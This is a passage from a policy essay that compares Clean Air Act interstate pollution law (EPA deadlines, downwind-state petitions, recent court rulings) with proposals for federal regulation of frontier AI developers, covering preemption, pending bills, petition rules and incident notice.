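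The better answer is to trade something inspectors can count. A government could cap the total computing power used to train frontier models and let developers buy and sell shares of it, so that companies decide who can use it best. But computing power isn't interchangeable the way tons of pollution are. Ten developers with $10^{25}$ operations each use the same total as one developer with $10^{26}$, and the single large model may be much more dangerous than any of the ten.

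Trading would tend to concentrate the allowance in one large model, because the developer with the most ambitious plans would outbid the others. The court in North Carolina v. EPA found the same defect in EPA's regional cap, which controlled the total but not necessarily a particular source. EPA's 2011 solution could help here too. A limit on each training run would stop one developer from using the whole allowance on a single model, and companies could trade freely below that limit.

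Some harms shouldn't be tradable. The Clean Air Act allows power plants to emit some nitrogen oxides, so a permit to emit a ton makes sense. No government would want to sell an AI company a permit to break into a hospital's network, even if the total number of break-ins stayed the same.

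## Imposing a federal plan when a state does not act

Once EPA has decided how much a state's sources must cut their emissions, the state gets the first chance to set binding limits on them. If it submits no plan, or an inadequate one, EPA must issue a federal plan. Congress arranged it this way partly because the Constitution doesn't let it order a state to pass regulations. But it can let the state choose between regulating an activity to a federal standard and leaving the job to the federal government. A federal plan therefore sets limits on the power plants and factories themselves and requires nothing of the state government. EPA can enforce those limits, and the Congressional Research Service notes that private citizens can also sue to enforce them.

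### Deadlines for the states and for EPA

A state has three years to submit its plan. EPA then has up to six months to check that the plan is complete and up to 12 more to approve or disapprove it. If EPA disapproves the plan, it has two years to replace it with a federal one.

The federal plan for the October 2015 ozone standard could have come out as late as April 2022 without anyone missing a deadline. That would have been too late to help the downwind areas with the mildest ozone problems, which had to meet the standard by August 2021.

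EPA was in fact very late. Texas, for example, submitted its plan early, according to the Fifth Circuit's *State of Texas v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi:

| Step | Latest date under the Act | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Texas submits its plan | October 2018 | August 2018 |
| EPA rules on the plan | February 2020 | January 2023 |
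| EPA issues a federal plan | February 2022 | March 2023 |

EPA keeps its power to act when it misses a deadline, and the state's plan doesn't become approved, but someone has to sue to make EPA act. Several environmental groups did, and in January 2023 a court approved a settlement that required EPA to issue federal plans for Pennsylvania, Utah and Virginia by March 15. EPA released its plan for all 23 states that day, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline.

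The Act also penalizes states. If a state hasn't fixed a faulty plan after 18 months, a company that wants to build a new plant there may have to cut two tons of existing pollution for every ton it adds. Six months later, the state starts to lose federal highway money. But these penalties apply only to plans for a state's own polluted areas and to plans that EPA has formally called on a state to revise, so they don't apply when EPA rejects an ordinary good neighbor plan. An upwind state that refuses to act therefore risks only that EPA will regulate its plants, roughly as a good state plan would have.

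A state may also have to write its plan without knowing how much pollution it must cut. In *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation*, the Supreme Court held that EPA doesn't have to give a state that figure before rejecting its plan. EPA often issues guidance anyway, and its guidance for the 2015 standard later helped undo the federal plan.

### What the regional programs achieved

EPA has run four large programs under the good neighbor provision. The first, which covered nitrogen oxides (NOx), is known as the NOx SIP Call because in 1998 EPA declared the state implementation plans (SIPs) of 22 states and the District of Columbia inadequate and called for new ones. EPA gave each state a summer emissions budget and let the state choose how to meet it. The states chose to join a trading program that EPA had designed, which began in some northeastern states in 2003 and in most of the others in 2004.

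| Program | Measured change in power plant emissions |
|---|---|
| 1998 NOx SIP Call | Summer nitrogen oxides from covered sources, which included some large industrial boilers, were 62% lower in 2008 than in 2000 |
| 2005 power plant program | Sulfur dioxide from power plants nationwide roughly halved between 2005 and 2010 |
| 2011 replacement | Sulfur dioxide fell 77% from 2009 to 2016, and summer nitrogen oxides fell 15% |
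| 2023 Good Neighbor Plan | Summer nitrogen oxides in the ten states where it covered power plants were 18% lower in 2023 than in 2022 |

A recession and cheap natural gas, which replaced a lot of coal, also lowered emissions in those years, so the totals can't show how much of the drop the programs caused.

The economists Olivier Deschênes, Michael Greenstone and Joseph Shapiro found a way around this for the first program, in *Defensive Investments and the Demand for Air Quality* (2017). The trading program applied only in certain states, only from May to September, and only from 2003 or 2004. They could therefore compare summer with winter, states in the program with states outside it, and the years before it with the years after. If $\Delta$ is the change from before to after,

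$$\text{effect} = (\Delta_{\text{summer}} - \Delta_{\text{winter}})_{\text{inside}} - (\Delta_{\text{summer}} - \Delta_{\text{winter}})_{\text{outside}}$$

Suppose that emissions in the participating states fell by 50 units in summer and 12 in winter, while elsewhere they fell by 8 and 6. The summer drop exceeded the winter drop by 38 units in the participating states and by 2 elsewhere, so the effect is a cut of 36 units. Subtracting the winter drop removes most of the influence of cheap gas, which would lower emissions in winter too. Subtracting the difference found elsewhere removes anything that made summers cleaner everywhere.

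By this method, the program cut summer nitrogen oxide emissions by more than a third and average summer ozone by about 6%. Spending on medicines fell by about $800 million a year and summer deaths by roughly 2,000 a year, mostly among people aged 75 or over. The deaths estimate is less certain than the emissions estimate, because many things besides ozone affect how many old people die in a summer. But this is much better evidence than a falling total, and it suggests that a federal program can do a great deal of good once it is running.

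Starting a program has been harder. A court suspended the 2011 program two days before it was due to start and later struck it down. The Supreme Court revived it in 2014, and it began in January 2015, three years late. Until then, the plants remained subject to the older program's weaker limits.

### Petitions from downwind states

A downwind state doesn't have to wait for this process, because section 126 of the Act lets it petition EPA about particular sources. EPA must hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days, though another section lets it extend that deadline by up to six months. If EPA agrees with the state, the source must shut down within three months unless it meets limits that EPA sets, and it must comply fully within three years.

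New Jersey used this route against the Portland Generating Station, a coal plant in Pennsylvania just across the Delaware River. The plant emitted about 30,000 tons of sulfur dioxide in 2009. EPA's modelling showed that the plant's emissions alone were enough to violate the sulfur dioxide standard in New Jersey. In 2011, EPA ordered the plant to cut its emissions by 81% within three years. The owner argued that EPA had to let Pennsylvania revise its own plan first, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2013. The plant stopped burning coal in 2014.

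New Jersey's case was relatively simple because sulfur dioxide comes straight out of the chimney and one plant emitted enough to violate the standard. Ozone comes from so many sources that a state must either name hundreds of them or explain why a few matter.

| Petition | Sources | Time EPA took | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, September 2010 | 1 coal plant in Pennsylvania | 13 months | Granted |
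| Maryland, November 2016 | 36 coal-burning units in five states | 22 months | Denied |
| New York, March 2018 | About 350 plants and factories in nine states | 18 months | Denied |

Maryland asked only that the owners of the 36 units properly run, in summer, the equipment they already had to remove nitrogen oxides. It had to sue to get any answer from EPA. In *Maryland v. EPA* (2020), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld most of EPA's denial. It accepted that EPA could judge petitions by the same steps and cost tests it uses for state plans. But it told EPA to reconsider its treatment of one cheaper kind of equipment. It also faulted EPA, in a related petition from Delaware, for asking whether the air would be clean by 2023 when Delaware's deadline was in 2021.

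Two months later, the same court threw out EPA's denial of New York's petition in *New York v. EPA* (2020). EPA had faulted New York for not providing enough evidence of what each source could do to cut its emissions and at what cost, but the court found that EPA hadn't explained what evidence would have been enough. New York won, but the ruling only required EPA to decide again, more than two years after the state filed a petition that EPA had 60 days to answer.

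Section 126 works best when a downwind state can identify one large source. Even then, the state depends on the EPA, which has been slow to issue federal plans.

### Twelve states leave the 2023 plan

By February 2023, EPA had rejected the good neighbor plans of 21 states. None had proposed new measures, because each had concluded that its existing controls were enough or that it didn't contribute significantly to ozone in any other state. The following month, EPA issued the Good Neighbor Plan for those states and two others that had submitted nothing. It covered power plants in 22 states and, for the first time, certain other industries in 20.

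States and companies challenged both the federal plan and EPA's rejections of the state plans. Challenging the rejections was a good strategy because, when a state has submitted its own plan, EPA can impose a federal one only if it has validly rejected the state's. If a court suspends the rejection, the federal plan loses its legal basis in that state. Texas and Louisiana won the first of these suspensions, called *stays*, on May 1, 2023, before EPA had officially published the federal plan. Over the next several months, courts in seven regions suspended the rejections for 12 states, and EPA had to suspend the federal plan there too.

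The 12 states accounted for more than 70% of the emissions that EPA had meant to address. EPA had written the plan to apply unchanged to the remaining states if any dropped out (Environmental Law Reporter, *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2024). Ohio, Indiana, West Virginia and several industry groups asked the Supreme Court to suspend the plan in the states it still covered.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court voted five to four to suspend EPA's "Good Neighbor" plan. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, objected that EPA hadn't explained why controls chosen for 23 states would still make sense for fewer. He wrote that "if there is an explanation, it does not appear in the final rule" (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA's "Good Neighbor" Emissions-Regulation Plan* (2024)).

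Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by the Court's three liberal justices. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Blocks EPA 'Good Neighbor' Ozone Emission Rule* quotes her description of the majority's argument as "an underdeveloped theory that is unlikely to succeed on the merits". Barrett thought EPA's method probably didn't depend on the number of states covered. EPA had looked at what equipment similar plants across the country already used and what it cost, and a filter for a plant in Ohio costs the same whether or not plants in Utah have to buy one.

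Barrett's point seems right about the cost of each ton, but it doesn't fully answer the majority, because the remaining cuts' effect downwind can still change when states leave the plan. EPA could hardly have modelled every combination, since 23 states can form more than 8 million groups, but it could have said in the rule which parts of its reasoning depended on which states were in the plan. It gave a fuller explanation that December, after the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back, so the task was evidently manageable.

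The Court also acted before any lower court had ruled on whether the plan was lawful. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan* criticizes the Court for deciding important public health cases on an emergency basis, without full briefing. EPA then suspended the plan in every remaining state, although it kept the limits from earlier programs in force. EPA issued its new explanation six weeks before a new president took office. In April 2025, the D.C. Circuit put the main case on hold at EPA's request, so no court has finally decided whether the plan was lawful.

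### One rejection notice, seven courts

EPA had wanted a single court to hear all these challenges. The Clean Air Act sends disputes over nationally applicable rules to the D.C. Circuit, and disputes over local or regional ones to the regional appeals court. EPA had rejected the 21 plans in one notice, using one method, and argued that this made the action national. In *Brief in Opposition*, Kuhn, Heyburn and Abrahamson (2025) argued for Kentucky that the rejection of its plan was a regional matter.

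The Supreme Court agreed with the states in *Oklahoma v. EPA* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that EPA's rejections of the Oklahoma and Utah plans were local or regional actions, and that the exception for decisions of nationwide scope didn't apply.

This reading is natural if each state's plan is a separate decision about that state. But smog from several states mixes before it reaches a single monitor, and different courts may now use different reasoning to judge each state's part. Under this ruling and *Ohio v. EPA*, a regional court can remove one state from a federal plan, and EPA must then be able to explain why the plan still makes sense for the others.

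### The upwind states' case

Kentucky had the strongest complaint about how EPA treated the states. It had followed EPA's 2018 guidance on modelling and thresholds, and so submitted a plan with no new emissions cuts. Judge Eric Murphy wrote in *Ky. Energy and Env't Cabinet v. EPA* (2024) that EPA then "sat on" the plan for about two years, well past its deadline. When EPA finally ruled, it used newer modelling and a lower threshold, and rejected the plan.

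The Sixth Circuit, Murphy's court, threw out EPA's rejection of Kentucky's plan. In a passage quoted in Legal Newsline's *Attorney General Coleman announces win for Kentucky from EPA's overreach*, the court said that the Act gives states the "primary responsibility" for controlling pollution within their borders, and that Kentucky lost its choice of how to do that when EPA imposed a federal plan. EPA could test Kentucky's plan against the newer modelling only because it ruled late, since that modelling didn't exist when the ruling was due.

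Texas went further and argued that states, not EPA, should decide in the first instance what it means to "contribute significantly". The upwind case is weaker here, because a host that can define its own duty to outsiders in vague terms will seldom find that it has one. Texas's own modelling, with the same 1% threshold that EPA used, linked it to 16 monitors in Arizona, California and Colorado. Texas then reasoned that these contributions mattered only if they occurred regularly on "several days with elevated ozone". The Fifth Circuit observed that Texas never said how many days "several" meant or how high "elevated" was.

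Cost was the other main objection. EPA put it at about $900 million a year. Hale (2024) reports that the plan was also expected to contribute to closing 14 gigawatts of coal plants by 2030. The National Association of Manufacturers told Utility Dive (2026) that the plan put reliable power, prices and jobs at risk. These costs fall mostly on the upwind states. But EPA expected the benefits to be many times larger, and predicted that the plan would prevent about 1,300 early deaths in 2026.

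### The downwind states' case

Downwind states point out that their own deadlines kept running while EPA and the upwind states argued. Areas with moderate ozone problems had until August 2024 to meet the standard, based on readings from 2021 to 2023. An area that misses its deadline can move into a stricter class with more obligations, even if most of its ozone comes from elsewhere. The law can therefore penalize a downwind state for pollution that an upwind state had a duty to prevent.

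Downwind states that have already reduced their pollution also have fewer cheap cuts left. ENR's *EPA Proposes Rolling Back Biden-Era Clean Air Good Neighbor Plan* quotes a critic of EPA's new policy, who said that without action upwind, these states end up "struggling to find even more difficult, more expensive ways" to reduce pollution further. Some upwind cuts, by contrast, would have needed no construction. According to CHEST (2026), an association of chest physicians, part of the plan's health benefit came from making plants run pollution controls they already had. Maryland had asked for much the same requirement in 2016.

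Kentucky's and Connecticut's complaints can both be fair, because EPA's delay hurt both states. Kentucky faced a test it hadn't prepared for, and Connecticut didn't get the pollution cuts before its deadline. The courts' remedy helped only Kentucky. When a court sends the rejection of a state's plan back to EPA, the upwind plants keep operating under the older limits, and nobody compensates the people breathing the smog. A court could instead have let the rejection stand while EPA fixed its reasoning, as the D.C. Circuit did with the 2005 program. That would have given EPA a reason to hurry without suspending the cuts.

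### EPA changes sides

In January 2024, EPA was defending the plan in court, and it argued in the Kentucky case that its 2018 memo on thresholds was not a "longstanding" policy that a state could have relied on (EPA 2024). In March 2025, under a new administration, EPA issued a statement about its plan to work with the states, announcing that it would reconsider what it now called the "so-called 'Good Neighbor Plan'". By January 2026, it was citing the states' reliance on the same memo as a reason to approve their plans.

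The January proposal would approve eight states' plans and leave in place earlier approvals for Iowa and Kansas, so ten states would have no further obligations under the 2015 standard. EPA called this a first phase and said it would deal with the remaining states later in a consistent way. It had not finalized the proposal by July 2026.

Approving a state's own plan protects the state more firmly than suspending the federal plan, because a later administration could lift a suspension. Once EPA approves a state's plan, it loses the authority to apply the federal plan there. A future EPA that disagreed would have to show that the approval was a mistake or that the state's plan had become inadequate, and then repeat much of the process.

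The proposal also affected a case that EPA had already won. In February 2025, EPA asked the Fifth Circuit to pause Texas's lawsuit while the agency's new leaders reviewed it. Texas opposed the pause, and the court went ahead. In March it upheld the rejection of Texas's plan, relying on EPA's statement that the newer modelling had "only confirmed" a conclusion EPA had reached on other grounds. Texas asked the court to reconsider. While that request was pending, EPA published the January 2026 proposal, which described the newer modelling as one of the bases for the 2023 rejections.

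In March 2026, the court withdrew its earlier opinion and threw out EPA's rejection of the plan. The court could no longer be confident about why EPA had rejected the plan, and EPA hadn't settled which threshold it would apply to Texas. The unsettled threshold is a sensible reason to send the case back. Relying on the uncertainty about EPA's reasons is more troubling, because it means that an agency's new leaders can weaken an old decision by describing it differently, without having to prove that it was wrong.

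Louisiana had lost in the same 2025 opinion but hadn't asked the court to reconsider, so the rejection of its plan stood. It asked in April 2026, and the court refused in July. Louisiana and its neighbor therefore have opposite results from the same court, partly because Louisiana didn't file a petition when its neighbor did.

Critics of the proposal have focused on its downwind effects. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA Unveils Proposal to Revoke Parts of Good Neighbor Plan* points out that EPA didn't analyze how exempting the states would affect emissions, air quality or health. In March, the group and 11 others told EPA that the proposal "unlawfully abdicates" its duty to make upwind states do their share (Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF, Allies Call on EPA to "Abandon Illegal Proposal"*, 2026). By contrast, the American Public Power Association, whose members are publicly owned utilities,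 supported the reconsideration in its comments (APPA, 2026).

If EPA makes the approvals final, downwind states can challenge them in court, but *Oklahoma v. EPA* may now make that harder. Each challenge might have to be brought in a court whose region includes the upwind state. The eight states lie in six judicial regions, so contesting every approval could take six lawsuits.

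## Building a federal backstop for AI in the United States

Despite delays in the air system, a statute requires EPA to act when a state does not. No federal agency has such a duty for AI. Congress has not required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to test those models, report incidents or meet a safety standard. Ordinary laws against fraud and hacking still apply to these developers.

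### Voluntary promises and one emergency order

The main federal safety program is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to some deadlines. By December 31, each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company can quit the accord without breaking any law.

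The government has also shown that it can act fast. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from it, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) points out that Congress designed those powers for other purposes and that Anthropic got no due process. The order was a sort of backstop, but it was entirely discretionary. A state that feared harm from a model would have had no right to ask for such an order, and nobody would have had a deadline to answer.

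### The campaign against state laws

California and New York have filled part of the gap with their transparency laws, and Illinois has added mandatory outside audits. Congress's most prominent response to state AI laws in 2025 was an attempt to stop them. In May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing almost any state or local rule about AI. Supporters later shortened it to five years, exempted laws that don't single out AI, and tied it to federal broadband money (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that supporters tried again that November through the annual defense bill and failed.

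President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) quotes the attorney general's instruction that the task force's "sole responsibility" was to challenge those inconsistent with the president's policy.

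In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law forced companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The state has since replaced the law with a milder one. The threat of a federal lawsuit may have contributed to the change, although the original law was already controversial.

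Minnesota did better with its ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued days before the ban took effect, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company. On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Neither lawsuit concerned the catastrophic-risk laws of California, New York or Illinois.

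### Ceilings and floors

When federal law overrides state law, lawyers say that it *preempts* it. A *federal floor* preempts only weaker state rules, so a state can demand more. A *federal ceiling* forbids states to go further. If $F$ is the strictness of the federal rule and $S$ that of the state's, a developer under a floor must meet

$$\max(F, S)$$

whereas under a ceiling it need only meet $F$, even if $F$ is zero.

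| Arrangement | If the state does nothing | If the state passes a strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law, as now | No duty | The state's duty |
| The 2025 moratorium | No duty | No duty |
| Federal rule as a ceiling | Federal duty | Federal duty only |
| Federal floor with a backstop, as for power plants | Federal duty | The state's stricter duty |

Until late 2026, most preemption proposals were ceilings. The most detailed was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published in June. It would have required safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. In exchange, for three years it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

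Courts usually judge a state law by what it does, whatever its wording. Bullock cites a Supreme Court case in which the Court ruled against a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state's chatbot safety law might be struck down if a developer could comply only by retraining its model. Florida's suit against OpenAI would probably have survived, because the draft exempted laws that apply to everyone.

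A federal ceiling can still serve an affected state if the federal rule is strong, because the rule protects the state's residents from a lax host state whether or not their own state can add to it. Federal law bars states from adding requirements for medical devices, for instance, but it also regulates those devices in great detail. The worry about AI is that Congress would stop states from regulating it before anyone knew how strong the federal rule would be.

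A Senate draft in September offered a better bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would override state AI laws, but would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The negotiators hadn't published its text.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three new bills that followed the November elections. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

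| Bill | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Sets no binding federal safety standard |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Requires a license before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, allows limits on how fast capabilities grow, and makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties |

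Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a floor more likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump would have to sign any bill that passes. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor so far. Some preemption may therefore return in exchange for Republican votes.

### Who should write the rules

Supporters of a single national rule point to how companies build and sell AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in December 2025 that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it everywhere over the internet. He considers this plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to govern how companies build models and states to police harmful uses, partly because startups can't afford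 to follow 50 sets of rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" in which states would hold off on regulating AI. Some politicians in California, the main host state, also favor uniform rules. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praising the original FRONTIER Act for replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform ones.

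The complaint about a patchwork of state AI rules is strongest when the rules conflict. If they differ only in strictness, a company that meets the strictest meets them all, and Bullock finds the transparency requirements in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical. It is still fair to object that the strictest state then decides for the other 49.

Supporters of state action reply that Congress hasn't decided anything. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), argues that a single national answer would be unwise for now because Americans disagree too much about what AI policy should achieve. In the meantime, having many governments keeps any one of them from controlling the outcome. Rubenstein doesn't assume that states will regulate well, but warns that in a time of rapid change "too little friction can be as dangerous as too much". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust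 but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

Bullock doubts that states have the capacity to regulate AI well. Illinois requires audits, but the developer picks and pays the auditor, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. No Illinois agency has explicit power to write detailed rules to prevent this. In California, xAI complied with the transparency law by publishing a bare outline of its safety practices, and the state has no realistic way to make the company disclose more. Bullock would let Congress take over one well-defined subject at a time, once it has decided how to regulate that subject. Electricity regulation developed this way. Cities regulated it first, states took the lead from 1907, and Congress took over interstate wholesale sales in 1935.

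Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to impose duties directly on AI developers. In an essay in June, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 the risks had seemed too unclear for binding rules to work well. By November he thought otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

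Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets rules that suit it, often by burdening its rivals. The charge looks weak where small rivals are concerned, because Anthropic's June proposal, as Quartz (2026) describes it, would cover only models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. The charge is stronger among the largest companies, since slowing everyone down could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead, although a compulsory wait would also set that company back the most. The charge is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to write the details, but it doesn't show that the duties are wrong.

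### A federal standard for AI

A backstop modeled on air pollution law would have five parts: a federal standard, a period for the host state to act, a federal rule if it doesn't, a right for other states to petition, and prompt notice to the places affected.

Congress can write the standard into the statute or leave it to an agency. Courts have become suspicious of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws, so they would have less reason to strike down a standard written into the statute. But an agency can update a test without waiting for a new law, and it can require safety documents to meet a minimum quality. It would be sensible for Congress to define the harm to prevent and set its highest acceptable probability, and for the agency to choose the tests.

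Congress must also decide whether the standard should account for AI's benefits. Air standards ignore cost, but *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft from Rep. Trahan's office, defines acceptable risk mitigation partly by a model's anticipated benefits. Weighing benefits against harms is reasonable, and the overall test in the first example also does this. But the federal standard will repeat the host's mistake if the agency counts profits at home in full and gives little weight to losses elsewhere.

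If the standard fails, the most likely sign is that every developer passes every year while serious incidents continue. A sign that it is too strict would be companies holding back models that outside testers consider harmless.

### The host's turn and the default rule

Air law lets the host state go first. If EPA and the states use all the time the Act allows, a federal plan can take six and a half years from a new standard. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, released the similar Fable 5 to the public in June, and followed it with Fable 5.2 in November. That is a release about every three and a half months:

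| Procedure | Time allowed | Releases in that time, at Anthropic's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Full air process, from standard to federal plan | 78 months | About 22 |
| State's turn alone, under air law | 36 months | About 10 |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act applies | 18 months | About 5 |
| EPA's deadline for answering a petition | 2 months | Less than 1 |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's 18-month timeline its biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once.

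Shorter deadlines would help, but Congress could also reverse the order by applying the federal rule from the first day and letting a state replace it with its own rule if that was at least as effective. Federal workplace safety law has worked this way since 1970. A host state benefits from delay under the air pollution system, but if a federal rule were already in force, delay would only postpone the state's own replacement.

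Waiting for California, as host, to act first would gain little, because a federal default that remained a floor would not stop the state from doing so. The case for waiting is that California already has a frontier AI law and officials who know it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reports that in November the state unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, which is more than its interests as host would lead one to expect.

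An agency could still take years to write the default rule, so Congress should put a simple version in the statute, so that even a crude rule is in force in the meantime. It might require developers to secure their weights, search their logs for break-ins, and hold back any model that shows certain dangerous abilities in tests. Letting host states act first can fail the way it did with air pollution, when 21 upwind states submitted plans that proposed no new measures. If the federal rule comes first, the risk is instead that the agency approves weak state substitutes.

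The duties should attach to each training run or release, so that new models don't require new rules. Lawmakers must then decide what happens if the government's testers are late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one framework that required testing before release but let the developer go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Cutting the testers' budget would be enough to weaken such a law. If the developer had to wait instead, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless product for months. One compromise is to let developers go ahead after the deadline unless early tests show a dangerous ability.

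### A petition that someone has to answer

A state that expects harm from a model should be able to ask the regulator to investigate the developer. EPA repeatedly missed its 60-day deadline for deciding petitions about upwind pollution, so the law must also specify what happens if the AI regulator misses its deadline.

If the petition fails automatically, the regulator can reject it by doing nothing. If it succeeds automatically, an overworked regulator may end up restricting a safe product, and a state could file petitions to protect a company of its own. If the state has to sue for an answer, as Maryland did, the deadline hardly matters. A better rule might be a temporary restriction when the expected damage from waiting exceeds the cost of the restriction. Write $q$ for the probability that the petition is right, $h$ for the damage each month if it is, and $c$ for the monthly cost of the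 restriction. The regulator should restrict the model when

$$q > \frac{c}{h}$$

Suppose cutting off an agent's internet access would cost its developer and users $20 million a month, and that, if the state is right, the agent would otherwise do $300 million of damage. Then the regulator should act if the state has more than a 1 in 15 chance of being right. If the damage would be irreversible, it should probably act on a smaller chance. The regulator's estimates of $q$ and $h$ will often be poor, so each restriction should expire after a month or two unless the regulator can justify renewing it.

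The petitioner also needs a fair burden of proof. An affected state should have to show only credible evidence of harm or danger, because it knows even less about what happens inside an AI company than New York knew about upwind factories. The regulator should then get the developer's logs. The backstop would be failing if petitions went unanswered, if courts repeatedly had to order the regulator to decide, or if the regulator consistently granted only petitions from the president's political allies.

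### Telling the affected place

A state can't petition about a harm it doesn't know about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI reported July's Hugging Face break-in to European regulators. American states had to write and ask for an explanation.

The law could require developers to report to a federal agency, to the affected state or to the victim. Reporting to one agency is simpler and helps keep an unpatched security flaw secret, but it works only if the agency passes on the warning. Telling the victim directly is faster. For a break-in, a developer should probably tell the victim and the regulator at the same time, and the regulator could tell the state's officials in confidence.

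A notice deadline that runs from discovery does little to speed up notice when the developer is slow to discover the incident. California's limit of 15 days from discovery would have required notice of the Medicare breach by August 27, which was 69 days after the breach and only 14 days before OpenAI sent it. The limit would not have sped up notice in the Philadelphia case, where Anthropic told the police 9 days after finding the false tip. Most of the delay in both cases came before the company knew. A useful notice rule would also require frequent searches of the logs, perhaps weekly for agents with internet access. Frequent searches cost money and produce false alarms, but without them a developer can postpone its duty to give notice by not looking. The searches aren't working if victims keep finding incidents before the developer does.

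### Regulating states or regulating companies

Nearly all of this could work without giving the host state a chance to act first. Air law works through states because pollution comes from thousands of local sources that state officials already inspect, and because a state can decide whether a power plant or a factory should cut emissions next. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier AI laboratories, few enough for a federal agency to deal with directly. The agency may also be able to test their models faster and more independently than private auditors could.

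AI models have more in common with cars and nuclear reactors than with thousands of industrial chimneys. The Clean Air Act treats cars differently from power plants. A few manufacturers sell the same cars everywhere, so federal standards bind the manufacturers, and states generally can't set their own, with an exception for California. Nuclear power is another precedent, since a federal commission licenses reactors. Courts have read the law as overriding state rules on radiation safety but leaving many other state rules about nuclear plants in place.

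Direct regulation also avoids having to decide which state an AI harm came from. In the Medicare case, California, Delaware and the state with the servers could each have claimed or denied being the source. A federal duty on OpenAI would apply whichever state was the source, even if the servers moved to Texas. State plans still make sense for data centers' power plants, which air law already covers.

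The drawback is that everything then depends on one regulator. EPA defended its ozone plan in court under one president and moved to undo it under the next, and an AI agency could do the same. Congress could guard against this by letting states set stricter rules than the federal one and letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties in court, as private citizens can enforce a federal air plan. States could then keep enforcing those duties even if a new administration lost interest, though companies would face more lawsuits and judges might interpret the same duty differently.

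A federal regulator would also count harm in all 50 states, which California has little reason to do. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, the federal limit on yearly risk is four times stricter than California's. But it is ten times looser than the limit everyone together would choose, because most of the people at risk live in other countries.

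## Setting conditions on entry to the affected jurisdiction's market

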